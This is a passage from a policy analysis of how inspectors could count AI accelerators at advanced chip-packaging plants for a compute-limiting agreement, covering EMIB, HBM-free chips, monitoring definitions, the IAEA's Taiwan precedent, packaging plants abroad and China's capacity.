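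An outside analyst could not convert an EMIB plant's monthly wafer count into packages with the formula that works for CoWoS, because EMIB uses much less silicon per package. The bridge in one of Intel's test packages measures 3 by 18 millimetres, so a dozen of them would use about 650 square millimetres of silicon, while a large one-piece silicon interposer uses 2,500. Futurum Group's *Packaging the AI Frontier* (2026) presents this saving as an advantage of EMIB.

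A cap on CoWoS alone would push orders towards Intel. UDN's *英特爾先進製程進化 成本比台積電CoWoS低50%* reports that MediaTek has said it helps customers use both CoWoS and Intel's EMIB-T, and that Intel advertises EMIB-T as able to accept designs from other packaging processes. It also repeats a claim, which Intel has not confirmed, that EMIB-T costs about half as much as CoWoS.

#### Bridges at OSAT companies, Samsung and panels

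AMD's own bridge technology, the Elevated Fanout Bridge (EFB), places the bridge above a standard substrate instead of inside it, so an OSAT company can do the assembly. According to Borecraft's blog post *AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC’s CoWoS bottleneck* (2026), AMD used EFB in its MI250X accelerator in 2021 and is now expanding the supply chain for it, with ASE and Powertech as the assemblers. The expansion seems to be at least partly for server processors, since TrendForce connects EFB with AMD's Venice. Inspectors could still count dies and memory, but they would have to do it at several companies and reconcile the shipments between them.

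Samsung's approach is closer to CoWoS-S. At the same 2026 conference, it proposed an eight-layer silicon interposer for HBM4E, the generation of memory after HBM4. Samsung said the interposer would need 20 per cent fewer layers than expected. This design proposal is not evidence of production at scale.

Samsung would be harder to monitor than Intel or TSMC because it makes HBM and logic chips as well as packages. If Samsung packaged its own dies with its own HBM, it would control every record in the balance, so inspectors themselves would need to count HBM stacks at its memory plants.

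Like TSMC with CoPoS, other companies want to replace round wafers with rectangular panels, which can hold larger packages. Powertech has qualified a panel-based version of EFB, according to TrendForce. Intel has shown an EMIB-T test package 240 millimetres on each side, with an area of about 67 reticles, but Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in the sample on display. Switching to panels would not affect a count of dies and memory stacks.

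#### Stacking dies on top of one another

In 3D stacking, the plant bonds one die on top of another, which makes the connections shorter than on an interposer. AMD's MI455X accelerator uses it together with CoWoS. According to TrendForce, four computing dies sit on each of two base dies, and CoWoS-L connects the base dies with 12 HBM4 stacks and two input-output dies. A count at the CoWoS line would therefore still include every MI455X. But the computing and base dies might arrive already bonded from another building. Inspectors would then see two objects where the recipe lists ten dies, so the recipe would have to specify at which stage they count.

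A bigger change would be to stack DRAM, the memory used in HBM, directly on the computing dies. Lee Seok-hee, an Intel executive who used to run SK hynix, has said the industry is paying attention to this idea, according to 张. Such a chip might need neither an interposer nor a separate HBM stack. Inspectors would then have to track DRAM dies, which are much more common than HBM stacks, or monitor the machines that bond DRAM to logic.

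Custom HBM has a base die built to one customer's design, whereas a standard stack works with any compatible logic die. Nvidia has announced that Feynman, a future GPU, will use custom HBM. Custom stacks would make monitoring easier in one way, because they would be hard to use in a different accelerator if stolen. A treaty that defined HBM by its standard interface would not cover them, but BIS's definition would, because it is based on bandwidth per square millimetre. The chip designer Marvell's example of a custom stack provides 4.1 terabytes per second. If it measures 11 by 11 millimetres, that is about 34 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, 17 times BIS's threshold.

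### Accelerators without HBM

Some chips avoid HBM by keeping data in SRAM, a very fast type of memory made on the logic die itself. This speed is useful for generating text, because a language model produces one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and the hardware generally has to read all of the model's parameters for each token. A model with 31 billion one-byte parameters takes up 31 gigabytes. One Rubin GPU, with 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, could read those parameters about 710 times a second, which limits it to about 710 tokens a second for a single user without further optimizations. Each read can serve many users, so the GPU's total output can be much higher.

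Nvidia's Groq 3 chip, the LP30, has only about 500 megabytes of memory but can read it at roughly 156 terabytes per second, seven times Rubin's rate. Nvidia obtained the design in a $20 billion deal with the start-up Groq in December 2025, and sells the chips in racks of 256 called Groq 3 LPX. Only Samsung makes the chip, on its 4-nanometre line, according to The Tribune's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip pushes Samsung foundry closer to profitability* (2026). The racks entered full production in August, according to Avcıoğlu's *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (2026).

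The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a Groq 3 LPX system at 3,431 tokens per second on Google's Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context. The fastest public service reached 870. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) points out that the comparison was uneven, since the Groq system handled one request at a time on a private service while the others were serving the public. The article does not identify the slower service's hardware, which may not have been an HBM accelerator.

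Nvidia reported that Rubin GPUs, which use HBM, performed three to five times better with Groq chips than alone. It tested them on a model with two trillion parameters and 400,000 tokens of stored context. Groq chips have too little memory to replace the GPUs at a reasonable cost. A model of one trillion one-byte parameters would fill about 2,000 of Groq's LP30 chips, or eight racks, but would fit on four Rubin GPUs. Nvidia presents the LP30 as a chip for generating tokens, while GPUs handle training and prompt processing.

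Sales estimates vary widely. I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* gives several hundred thousand chips in 2026, with a target of doubling that in 2027. Deep News' *Ming-Chi Kuo* reports that Kuo expected 4–5 million over the two years. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* reports supply-chain estimates of 1.5 million in 2026 and 2.5 million in 2027, including a second model, the LP35.

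A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. A Groq 3 LPX rack performs 315,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 1,230 trillion per LP30 chip, so an LP30 has a TPP of about 9,800, which is 62 per cent of an H100's. Four million LP30s would have the computing power of 2.5 million H100s, or about a million Blackwells, and a packaging count at TSMC would include none of it. At the low end, 900,000 chips over two years would equal about 560,000 H100s.

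Cerebras avoids CoWoS by using a whole wafer as one processor instead of cutting it into dies. Cerebras (2026) advertises that its machines need no HBM, CoWoS or 3-nanometre production, and says that they run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second. Its engineers claim that the new CS4 system is up to 30 times faster than GPUs and has 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin chip. The bandwidth figure appears to compare a rack of three wafers with a single GPU. A full NVL72 rack has about 1.6 petabytes per second of bandwidth, so the CS4's 43 petabytes per second is about 27 times as much.

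Cerebras does not publish how many machines it makes. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $180 million, less than 2 per cent of what Nvidia earned from Blackwell alone in the quarter ending in January 2025. But the company plans to increase manufacturing capacity more than tenfold in 2026, and has $25.4 billion of contracted work still to deliver. About 70 per cent of its revenue came from cloud and other services, and Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations* noted that hardware sales had fallen. This should help inspectors, because machines that Cerebras operates are easier to locate than those it has sold. TSMC supplies the wafers, and each wafer can become at most one processor, so counting wafers at the fab would give a firm upper limit on the number of processors.

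Accelerators with cheaper conventional memory are less prominent. Nvidia planned one with graphics memory, the Rubin CPX, but withdrew it to focus on the Groq chips. Gaming GPUs also have graphics memory, and some AI developers use them, although Epoch AI excludes them from its count of Nvidia's AI chips. Low-power memory, the kind used in phones, is starting to supplement HBM in large accelerators. AMD's MI450 and MI500 GPUs will support it for extra capacity, according to Ahmad and colleagues.

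### Server processors on CoWoS lines

An agreement also has to deal with the opposite problem, chips that use CoWoS but do little AI work, such as Nvidia's 88-core Vera server processor. According to ServeTheHome, Vera is Nvidia's first processor to put memory controllers and input-output circuits on separate dies, and those dies need good connections. Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Venice Could Ship More CPUs Than NVIDIA Vera in 2027* lists Vera among the products Nvidia packages with CoWoS.

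Vera uses low-power memory rather than HBM, and Nvidia puts its memory bandwidth at up to 1.2 terabytes per second. Each core has six 128-bit units that can work on 8-bit numbers. If every unit completed 16 multiply-add operations per cycle at an assumed 3.5 gigahertz, Vera's TPP would be about 470, or 3 per cent of an H100's.

AMD's Venice is a similar case, though its packaging is less certain. AMD says only that it uses CoWoS-L across its wider AI and data-centre range. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* lists CoWoS-L for Venice as a whole, while another TrendForce article forecasts it only for some high-end models. Venice could therefore be packaged on a CoWoS line and on an OSAT company's EFB line at the same time.

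Digital Citizen reports projections of 6.75 million Venice and 5.75 million Vera processors in 2027, though its *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* puts Vera at about 5 million. Together, the two would equal almost half the number of high-end accelerators that DIGITIMES expects. Not all of these processors will go through CoWoS, but inspectors who counted every CoWoS package as an AI chip could overcount by millions.

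### Defining the monitored step

Negotiators could define the monitored step by brand name, process, the presence of HBM, or performance. The table applies each definition to Google's next TPU (assuming that Intel packages it with EMIB-T), the LP30 and Vera. A good definition would include the TPU and the LP30 but leave out Vera.

| Definition | Google TPU on EMIB-T | Groq LP30 | Nvidia Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
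| Any package made with CoWoS | Missed | Missed | Wrongly included |
| Any package made with 2.5D packaging | Included | Missed | Wrongly included |
| Any package containing HBM | Included | Missed | Left out |
| Any package above a set TPP | Included | Included if the limit is low enough | Left out |

Defining the monitored packaging by the brand name CoWoS gives the worst result. It would miss Intel's Foveros-S, Foveros-R and Foveros-B, which closely resemble CoWoS-S, CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L. TSMC could also move its customers to CoPoS, which has a different name.

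Defining the step by process solves that problem but still includes Vera, which makes the definition too broad for counting AI chips. The breadth is useful for an agreement that limits capacity. A line that packages server processors today could package accelerators after a breakout, so the parties would need to know about every 2.5D line, whatever it was making.

A definition based on HBM would include the TPU but not Vera, and inspectors can check for HBM in delivery records and by looking at the package before the lid goes on. The definition would also include a few non-AI products, such as Fujitsu's supercomputer processor. Its main weakness is that it would miss the LP30, along with Cerebras's wafers and any future chip with DRAM stacked directly on the logic.

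A performance threshold classifies all three products correctly only if it is carefully chosen. A threshold of one H100 would miss the LP30, even though 26 LP30s together exceed the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would allow in an unmonitored cluster. A much lower threshold would include fast gaming GPUs. Inspectors also can't determine a chip's TPP by looking at it, so somebody would have to test samples, as BIS requires for H200 exports. BIS's substitute for performance, the number of transistors that could fit on the dies, would not help, because a large server processor also has tens of billions of transistors.

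A performance definition would also require inspections outside the advanced packaging plants. The LP30 has no memory stacks to connect, so it doesn't need a 2.5D line, and probably far more plants could package it. It would be simpler to count the chips at Samsung's fab, where they are all made.

The best approach is probably to use both HBM and performance as criteria. The packaging rule could cover any operation, by any company, that joins a logic die to DRAM above BIS's bandwidth threshold for HBM. This would include the TPU, the MI455X and a future chip with DRAM on top of its logic, but not Vera. A second rule could require fabs to report any design above a fairly low TPP that skips this operation, which would cover the LP30 and Cerebras's chips. Gaming GPUs would need an exemption or a separate count, and negotiators would have to accept some risk that buyers would gather them into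 clusters.

The packaging rule should specify DRAM, because a rule based on the bandwidth of any memory in the package could include ordinary server processors. These processors also contain SRAM. Vera, for example, has 164 megabytes of shared cache, about a third as much memory as an LP30.

Inspectors at a CoWoS plant would still have to check some of the exempt packages, because a manufacturer could label accelerators as server processors. If the accelerators used HBM, inspectors would see from the memory balance that stacks had gone into a product that needed none. Accelerators that relied on SRAM would not affect the memory balance, so inspectors would have to take a few packages labelled as Vera processors from the line and run them.

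## Taiwan and the packaging plants being built elsewhere

Whichever definition negotiators choose, most of the packages it covers will come from Taiwan for several more years. TSMC's Arizona fabs already make advanced logic dies, but all of the company's packaging lines are in Taiwan. It flies the Arizona wafers there for packaging, according to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid.

This concentration would make an agreement simpler. Inspectors would need only one government's permission to visit the most important plants, and one company keeps most of the records. TSMC also has to declare the wafers on these flights to customs and can't quietly change the declarations later, so inspectors would have a count of some logic dies that is independent of TSMC's own records.

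But a blockade, a war or a large earthquake could stop both production and the count. A count that relies on one company also depends on that company's honesty.

The harder problem is Taiwan's legal status. Taiwan governs itself under the name Republic of China, while the People's Republic of China claims it as a province. In 1971 the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing, and most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state. Taiwan therefore can't join a treaty open only to UN members, and the United States and China could end up writing rules for factories whose government hadn't signed the treaty. Beijing might offer to accept inspections on Taiwan's behalf, but Taipei would almost certainly reject that.

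### How nuclear inspectors work in Taiwan

The IAEA has dealt with the same problem for more than half a century. Its work in Taiwan grew out of a condition of sale. In 1955, the United States and Taiwan signed an agreement on peaceful uses of atomic energy, and American inspectors checked Taiwan's compliance, according to *IAEA*, a page by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. In 1964, the two governments transferred the inspections to the IAEA through a three-way agreement. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) contains the agreement that replaced it.

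The IAEA keeps an inventory of nuclear items for each government. When the United States sends Taiwan a reactor part or a batch of fuel, the two governments jointly notify the IAEA, normally within two weeks of its arrival. They report the quantity, the shipper and the receiver, and the IAEA adds the item to Taiwan's inventory. The IAEA also lists a facility for as long as it contains listed equipment or processes listed material, and lists any plutonium the facility produces. Taiwan can send listed items to a third country only if the IAEA, or a comparable system that the IAEA accepts, will safeguard them there.

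The United States suspends its own inspection rights only while an item is on Taiwan's inventory. If the IAEA's board decides that the agency can't verify how Taiwan is using an item, the item comes off the inventory and the American rights take effect again. The IAEA may then give the United States the information it holds.

These inspections rest on an American supply agreement, so they don't depend on Taiwan belonging to any international organization. They continued after Taiwan left the UN and the IAEA in 1971, though that was not certain at the time. In a 1972 cable, the Romanian diplomat Aninoiu reported that the IAEA wanted to consult Beijing and was willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while telling the Chinese government all the details.

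The arrangement became stricter in 1998, when Taiwan accepted the measures in the IAEA's Additional Protocol through an exchange of letters. The protocol widens inspectors' access, and the Nuclear Safety Commission says inspectors now make routine and unannounced visits. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote. Another footnote disclaims any opinion on the legal status of any territory.

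The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969) covers a research reactor that later became part of a covert Taiwanese effort to develop nuclear weapons. Taiwan shut the reactor down in 1988 under American pressure. Inspections contributed to this outcome, but so did Taiwan's dependence on the United States. Supporters of Taiwan nonetheless sometimes present its non-proliferation record as a model. An opinion article in Defense One (2020), for example, called its credentials "stellar" and argued for its admission to the IAEA.

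### Could the same arrangement work for chips?

Proposals for AI agreements already include bookkeeping, seals and cameras modeled on the IAEA's. It is unclear whether anyone has drafted a version of the IAEA's Taiwan agreement for chips, but its main parts would be fairly easy to adapt.

Suppose the United States, Taiwan and a new chip agency signed a three-way agreement. Memory makers would report each HBM shipment to the agency, and toolmakers would report each bonder. The inventory would include every packaging plant that held a listed bonder and every package that contained listed memory. TSMC could ship packages only to places where the agency, or an equivalent body, could check on them. If the agency lost access to a plant, the United States would regain any rights it had suspended.

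The last step is weak because the United States has few such rights to suspend. BIS claims authority over foreign chips that depend on American technology, much as listing spreads in the nuclear agreement. But its packaging rules give it attestations and records, not a standing right to send inspectors into Taiwanese plants. The United States would have to negotiate that right before it could let anyone else use it.

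The United States also has a weaker bargaining position than it did in 1955. Taiwan needed American nuclear technology then, and the United States needed nothing comparable from Taiwan. Now Nvidia and AMD need TSMC at least as much as TSMC needs American tools. Taipei could ask for a lot in exchange for access, such as a vote in the agency or a veto over particular inspectors.

Beijing's attitude is harder to predict. It had a reason to tolerate nuclear inspections, since they made a Taiwanese bomb less likely, and it would similarly gain from a verified limit on the chips that TSMC makes for American companies. However, under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each verify compliance independently, and Taiwan would be very reluctant to let Chinese officials into its most valuable factories. The IAEA avoids this problem by using its own inspectors and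 keeping Beijing informed. It is unclear whether Beijing would accept that arrangement for chips, because it would have far more to learn from visiting TSMC than from visiting a power reactor.

### What Taiwanese law protects

Inspectors would also have to work within Taiwan's secrecy laws. In December 2023, Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council published its first list of core technologies that it considers crucial to national security. Its 22 entries included chipmaking at 14 nanometres and advanced chip packaging (Taipei Times, 2023). TrendForce's *Taiwan Lists 22 Critical Technologies to Face Strict Controls* (2023) gives the packaging entry as "heterogeneous integration packaging", which means joining different kinds of die in one package. Taiwanese chip companies had complained for years that Chinese competitors were poaching their engineers and stealing secrets. The council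 planned to review the list three months later and expected to add to it.

The National Security Act, which Taiwan amended in 2022, gives the list legal force. Anyone who passes trade secrets in a listed technology to China or another foreign power can face up to 12 years in prison.

These rules seem aimed at leaks rather than transfers a company chooses to make. TSMC and Amkor announced in 2024 that they would bring several of TSMC's packaging technologies to Arizona, and in 2026 TSMC agreed to have GlobalFoundries make interposers for it in New York. Taiwan's government may have had to approve these deals, and it could refuse others, but the list didn't stop TSMC from sharing packaging work with partners it trusted.

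An inspection agreement would need a similar exception, because an inspector who photographed a bonder's settings and took the pictures home might be carrying a protected secret. Taiwan could exempt the agency's staff, but only for the records and rooms that the agreement covers. Without an exemption, engineers at the plant might hesitate to answer an inspector's questions, since they would be the ones risking prison.

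### Plants outside Taiwan and China

Most of the planned capacity outside Taiwan is still under construction or has only been announced. The United States started from a low base. In an explainer written a few years ago, CSIS put the American share of world packaging capacity at 3 per cent and named Intel as the only chip company with large advanced packaging plants in the country. It also noted that Amkor, though headquartered in the United States, had nearly all its advanced capacity in Asia.

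Intel is still the furthest ahead. Jacobs's *Intel is in talks with Google and Amazon to power AI chips* reports that it used $500 million from the US government to turn two neighbouring fabs in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, one of them idle for years, into packaging lines. In March 2026, Malay Mail's *Anwar says Intel boss Tan Lip Bu has outlined Malaysia investment* reported that a second site, in Malaysia, would open later in the year, beginning with assembly and testing. Intel met that target. UDN's *英特爾檳城先進封裝廠啟動 兩年擬投27億美元裝機* says the first phase of the plant, in Penang, has begun operating, five years after Intel broke ground.

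At a press briefing on 4 December 2026, Intel said it had begun initial production of an EMIB-T package nine reticles in size, and that HBM from all three big memory makers had qualified for it, according to UDN's *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位*. Intel claimed to be the only company producing packages that large. Two months earlier, TSMC's chief executive had said that nobody else was producing packages even at five reticles. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims, and Intel has not yet reached volume production, which it expects to build up quickly in 2027.

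Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, told Reuters in April 2026 that the company aimed to have CoWoS and 3D stacking in Arizona before 2029, and TSMC said construction had started, according to UDN's *台積電高層：擬2029年前在亞利桑那州啟用晶片封裝廠*. UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠* reports that TSMC had meant to start with panel packaging there but switched to CoWoS because of strong demand for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. TrendForce still expects panel packaging to reach Arizona eventually. The same UDN article also gives a commercial reason for the move to Arizona, which is that chips returning to the United States after packaging in Taiwan face a tariff of at least 15 per cent. On 4 December, TSMC broke ground on the fifth phase of its Arizona campus, part of a $265 billion plan that EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* says includes packaging.

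Amkor expects to open its packaging plant in Arizona before TSMC does. In June 2026 the two companies signed a ten-year agreement to expand packaging there (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). A month later Nvidia promised Amkor a prepayment of $1.5 billion for packaging and testing in the state (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). In September, Amkor said that customers' commitments already exceeded the capacity of the first phase and announced a second phase almost twice as large. Amkor is also expanding for AI packaging at Gwangju, South Korea, where it has worked since the 1990s (Evertiq, 2026, *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea*).

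Two other projects in the United States would supply parts rather than finished packages. GlobalFoundries will make TSMC's interposers at Malta, New York, according to CNA's *GlobalFoundries to make key AI chip component for TSMC*. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* notes that the deal is for CoWoS-S and doesn't cover attaching dies, mounting modules on substrates or testing. Blackwell and Rubin use CoWoS-L, so these interposers won't suit Nvidia's main products unless the contract widens, though GlobalFoundries describes the agreement as a basis for adding capacity over several generations of products. SK hynix announced in April 2024 that it would build a plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, to package HBM.

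In April 2024, Samsung planned to include advanced packaging in its expansion at Taylor, Texas, but the US government's final grant that December covered logic fabs and research, not the packaging plant.

| Stage in December 2026 | Owner and place | Work | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Intel, New Mexico | EMIB and Foveros packaging, and EMIB bridges | Two converted fabs | In volume production |
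| Working, first phase | Intel, Penang | EMIB and Foveros Direct | 66,000 m² of cleanroom, with $2.7 billion for tools and automation | Opening ceremony in January 2027, tools arriving through 2028 |
| Building | Amkor, Arizona, phase 1 | Bumping, wafer testing, assembly and final test | 33,000 m² of cleanroom | Production from early 2028 |
| Building | TSMC, Arizona | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Two plants planned | First plant before 2029 |
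| Building | Amkor, Gwangju | AI packaging | One new building | Ground-breaking in November 2026 |
| Announced | GlobalFoundries, New York | Silicon interposers | $2 billion over five years | Ramp-up from the first half of 2028 |
| Announced | SK hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | $3.87 billion | Production from the second half of 2028 |
| Announced | Amkor, Arizona, phase 2 | Same as phase 1 | 60,000 m² of cleanroom | Construction from late 2027, completion by the end of 2029 |
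| Announced | SPIL, Arizona | Advanced packaging | Unknown | Unknown |

The completion date for the second phase is Amkor's own, and the company warns investors that it may not build the campus on time or at all.

The plants' floor areas do not convert neatly into wafers per month. Amkor's Arizona campus will also test wafers and is due to handle the packaging that Apple uses for its processors. Some of the floor space at Penang may hold hybrid bonders for stacking dies, which adds little to a wafer count.

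### Taiwan's share in 2028

Press estimates allow a rough calculation of Taiwan's share of the world's packaging capacity in 2028, excluding China. TecnoAndroid, relaying the Taiwanese press, puts TSMC's capacity at 260,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, and the 2028 capacity of Intel's EMIB-T at the equivalent of 40,000–45,000 CoWoS wafers a month. If all of TSMC's lines were in Taiwan and Intel were the only other producer, Taiwan would have 85–87 per cent.

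That comparison leaves out the OSAT companies and TSMC's Arizona plant. A fuller version is:

Taiwan's share = (*T* − *A* + *E*) / (*T* + *E* + *I* + *K*)

*T* is TSMC's total capacity, *A* is its Arizona capacity, *E* is ASE's capacity including SPIL, *I* is Intel's, and *K* is Amkor's. DIGITIMES expects ASE to have 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and Amkor 20,000. The table assumes that neither company's capacity grows in 2028 unless stated, that all of ASE's lines are in Taiwan, that all of Amkor's and Intel's are elsewhere, and that Intel reaches 42,500 wafers a month.

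| Assumption about 2028 | In Taiwan (wafers per month) | Elsewhere (wafers per month) | Taiwan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC has no working line in Arizona | 305,000 | 62,500 | 83% |
| TSMC has 20,000 in Arizona | 285,000 | 82,500 | 78% |
| TSMC has 40,000 in Arizona and Amkor doubles to 40,000 | 265,000 | 122,500 | 68% |

The first two rows are the most plausible. Zhang's target is only to have CoWoS in Arizona before 2029, and a plant that opened late in 2028 would still be installing tools at the end of the year. About four-fifths is therefore a reasonable central estimate of Taiwan's share. Taiwan would lose its majority only if TSMC put more than about 121,000 of its 260,000 wafers in Arizona, and nothing announced so far suggests that it will do so in 2028.

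The table's inputs are uncertain. TecnoAndroid's figure of 260,000 probably comes from the same Taiwanese report that AsiaAI.FYI summarised, so it is not independent support. Intel's figure depends on how analysts converted EMIB-T, which has no interposer wafer, into CoWoS wafers. It may also include work that Amkor does for Intel, which the table would then count twice. If Intel stayed at the 15,000–20,000 forecast for 2027, Taiwan's share in the first row would rise to 89 per cent. The table omits Samsung because there is no comparable estimate for it, and including it would lower every share.

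The percentages also make the change look smaller than it is. The 62,500 wafers a month outside Taiwan in the first row are nearly as many as TSMC could process at the end of 2025. Even if Taiwan's plants shut down, the rest of the world could in principle package about as many accelerators as were packaged in 2025, as long as it could get the dies and memory.

### What an agreement would have to change

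With packaging plants being built elsewhere, an agreement that covered TSMC's lines in Taiwan would now also need the United States, Malaysia and South Korea. Malaysia is an awkward case because the United States would be asking for its help in monitoring a plant while treating its companies as a diversion risk. The Malaysian government has welcomed Intel's plant, but in November 2026 BIS made Malaysia one of the five newly controlled countries whose chip designers can no longer rely on a packager's attestation.

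Smaller plants are easier to check individually. The 4,000 packages that could fill a data centre too small for satellites to find reliably are 0.27 per cent of a 100,000-wafer line's monthly output, but 1.3 per cent of a 20,000-wafer line's. A balance too crude for the large line might be good enough for the small one. But a government that controlled five such small lines could take 800 packages from each, so inspectors would have to add up discrepancies across sites as well as over time.

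More companies will also handle the work. According to UDN, Amkor and SPIL will build lines in Arizona for mounting modules on substrates, so that TSMC can concentrate on placing dies when it needs to. A package might then go from TSMC to Amkor and on to KYEC for testing. If each company lost track of 0.5 per cent of the memory, the combined loss on a 20,000-wafer line would be enough memory for about 4,500 packages a month.

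On the other hand, splitting the work would give inspectors records that TSMC doesn't control. According to Tom's Hardware, a silicon interposer is generally specific to one processor design, because the dies and memory have to line up with its wiring. Each CoWoS-S package needs exactly one interposer, so if GlobalFoundries reported how many of each design it had shipped, inspectors would know the most packages that TSMC could have made from them. Similarly, Intel makes the bridges for EMIB in New Mexico. If Penang depends on those bridges, the number leaving New Mexico would cap how many packages Penang could make. The cap would be loose because designs use different numbers of bridges, and Jacobs reports that the largest EMIB-T packages can hold more than 38.

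#### Access for American inspectors

Plants in Arizona and New Mexico would be much easier for the US government to inspect. Congress could require resident inspectors there, as American law does at nuclear power plants. The government has helped pay for some of the packaging lines there and could make reporting a condition of future grants. Amkor won't start building its second phase until late 2027, which leaves time to design it with inspectors in mind.

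China would gain little from inspections that only Americans carried out, so it would want an international agency to inspect plants in Arizona as well as Taiwan. The 1972 nuclear agreement is a useful precedent because it included an inventory for the United States too. If Taiwan sent certain nuclear material to America, the IAEA could follow it there, and its inspectors had legal immunities under American law. Only a narrow list of material was covered, but Washington has accepted foreign inspectors as part of a deal about Taiwan before.

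American plants would also make Beijing more worried about breakout. The United States can't now turn its Arizona dies into CoWoS packages without Taiwan. If TSMC had 20,000 wafers a month of CoWoS capacity in Arizona, that line could make about 300,000 Blackwell-sized packages a month at a 95 per cent yield. The line would still need HBM, most of which comes from South Korea, though SK hynix's Indiana plant could reduce that dependence if it packaged enough.

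The IAEA identifies the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take, treating two years or less as "near term". It checks the shortest routes most often. A chip agency could rank packaging plants the same way. A plant with idle bonders and a warehouse of HBM could begin shipping extra accelerators in about two months, so it would need far more visits than an empty building waiting for tools.

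#### Taiwan's leverage

Taiwan's bargaining power depends on how much other governments need its plants. While nearly all CoWoS packaging happens there, Taipei can make its cooperation conditional on being treated as a party to any agreement, because an agreement without it would miss most of the world's AI chips. With four-fifths of capacity in 2028, it could still set that condition. Its position will weaken as the absolute amount of capacity elsewhere grows, because a coalition could begin planning to proceed without Taiwan.

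Taiwan could slow the spread of packaging plants by restricting technology transfers, but that would hurt TSMC, whose customers want American plants and are paying for some of them. Taiwan also has a reason to welcome some of the spread. If its factories were no longer the only place to finish an AI chip, China and the United States would have less reason to fight over them or destroy them. But others argue that the United States would defend Taiwan because it depends on Taiwan's chips. Either way, Taipei has more to offer an agency now than it is likely to have after 2029.

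#### Whose records cover most chips

TSMC will run the Arizona plants as well as the Taiwanese ones, so its records will remain the most important. It has about 71 per cent of total capacity across its sites (the first two rows of the table). But its records would be in two jurisdictions, and a Taiwanese court order might not give access to the ones in Phoenix. The other 29 per cent of capacity would belong to Intel, ASE and Amkor, which compete with TSMC and with one another and have no reason to use the same product codes or count rejects at the same stage.

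An agency could avoid much of this trouble by first agreeing on a common record format with TSMC, then requiring the other companies to adopt it as they install their tools. That would be cheap for a plant like Penang, where Intel is still setting up its automation, and much more expensive for one that has run its own system for five years.

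## Packaging capacity in China

China packages its own AI accelerators, so inspecting every plant in Taiwan, the United States, Malaysia and South Korea would still miss them. Most are Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of the computing power Nvidia will ship, but it could fill 88 data centres of the size that satellites can usually find.

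### Which firms can package AI chips

China's biggest packaging firms, including JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and Huatian, built their expertise on decades of outsourced assembly. The most important firm for AI is the newer SJ Semiconductor, based in Jiangyin, Jiangsu province. 张 describes it as the only Chinese company that makes silicon-based 2.5D packages on a large scale, with about 8 per cent of the world market. It earned about 85 per cent of mainland China's 2.5D packaging revenue in 2024, according to consultancy figures from its prospectus cited in *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (Chen and Li, 2025).

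The prospectus claims that SJ Semiconductor is not a technological generation behind the world's leaders in packaging with silicon interposers. The production stages listed in its *盛合晶微半导体有限公司2026年半年度报告* (2026) make that plausible, but they also show that the company is at least two years behind TSMC on newer kinds of interposer.

| Interposer | TSMC | SJ Semiconductor, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One piece of silicon | In volume since 2012, up to 3.3 reticles | In volume, up to about 3 reticles |
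| Polymer with copper wiring | In volume since 2023 | Small trial runs |
| Small silicon bridges | In volume since 2024 | Process verified, not yet in volume |

SJ Semiconductor has also developed a bridge process for six-reticle packages but has yet to move customers' products onto it. JCET showed a design for packaging HBM3E at a trade fair in 2026, but Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that JCET itself lacks the means to manufacture it.

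The clearest capacity figures are for plants that SJ Semiconductor plans to build. One project, costing 8.4 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), will add 16,000 wafers a month of 2.5D and related packaging, and another will add 4,000 a month of 3D stacking. The first costs about $77,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, near the bottom of the range implied by TSMC's spending. In May and June 2026 the company also broke ground on projects in Jiangyin (9.8 billion yuan) and Shanghai (10 billion yuan). JCET plans a 7.8 billion yuan plant in Shanghai, and Tongfu and Huatian are expanding too, according to UDN's *大陸三大封測廠獲利都成長 長電科技上半年淨利增79%*. 张 reports worries that much of this capacity will open around 2028 and go unused.

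Yield figures are scarcer. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of Ascend packages work, compared with the 98 per cent reported for CoWoS.

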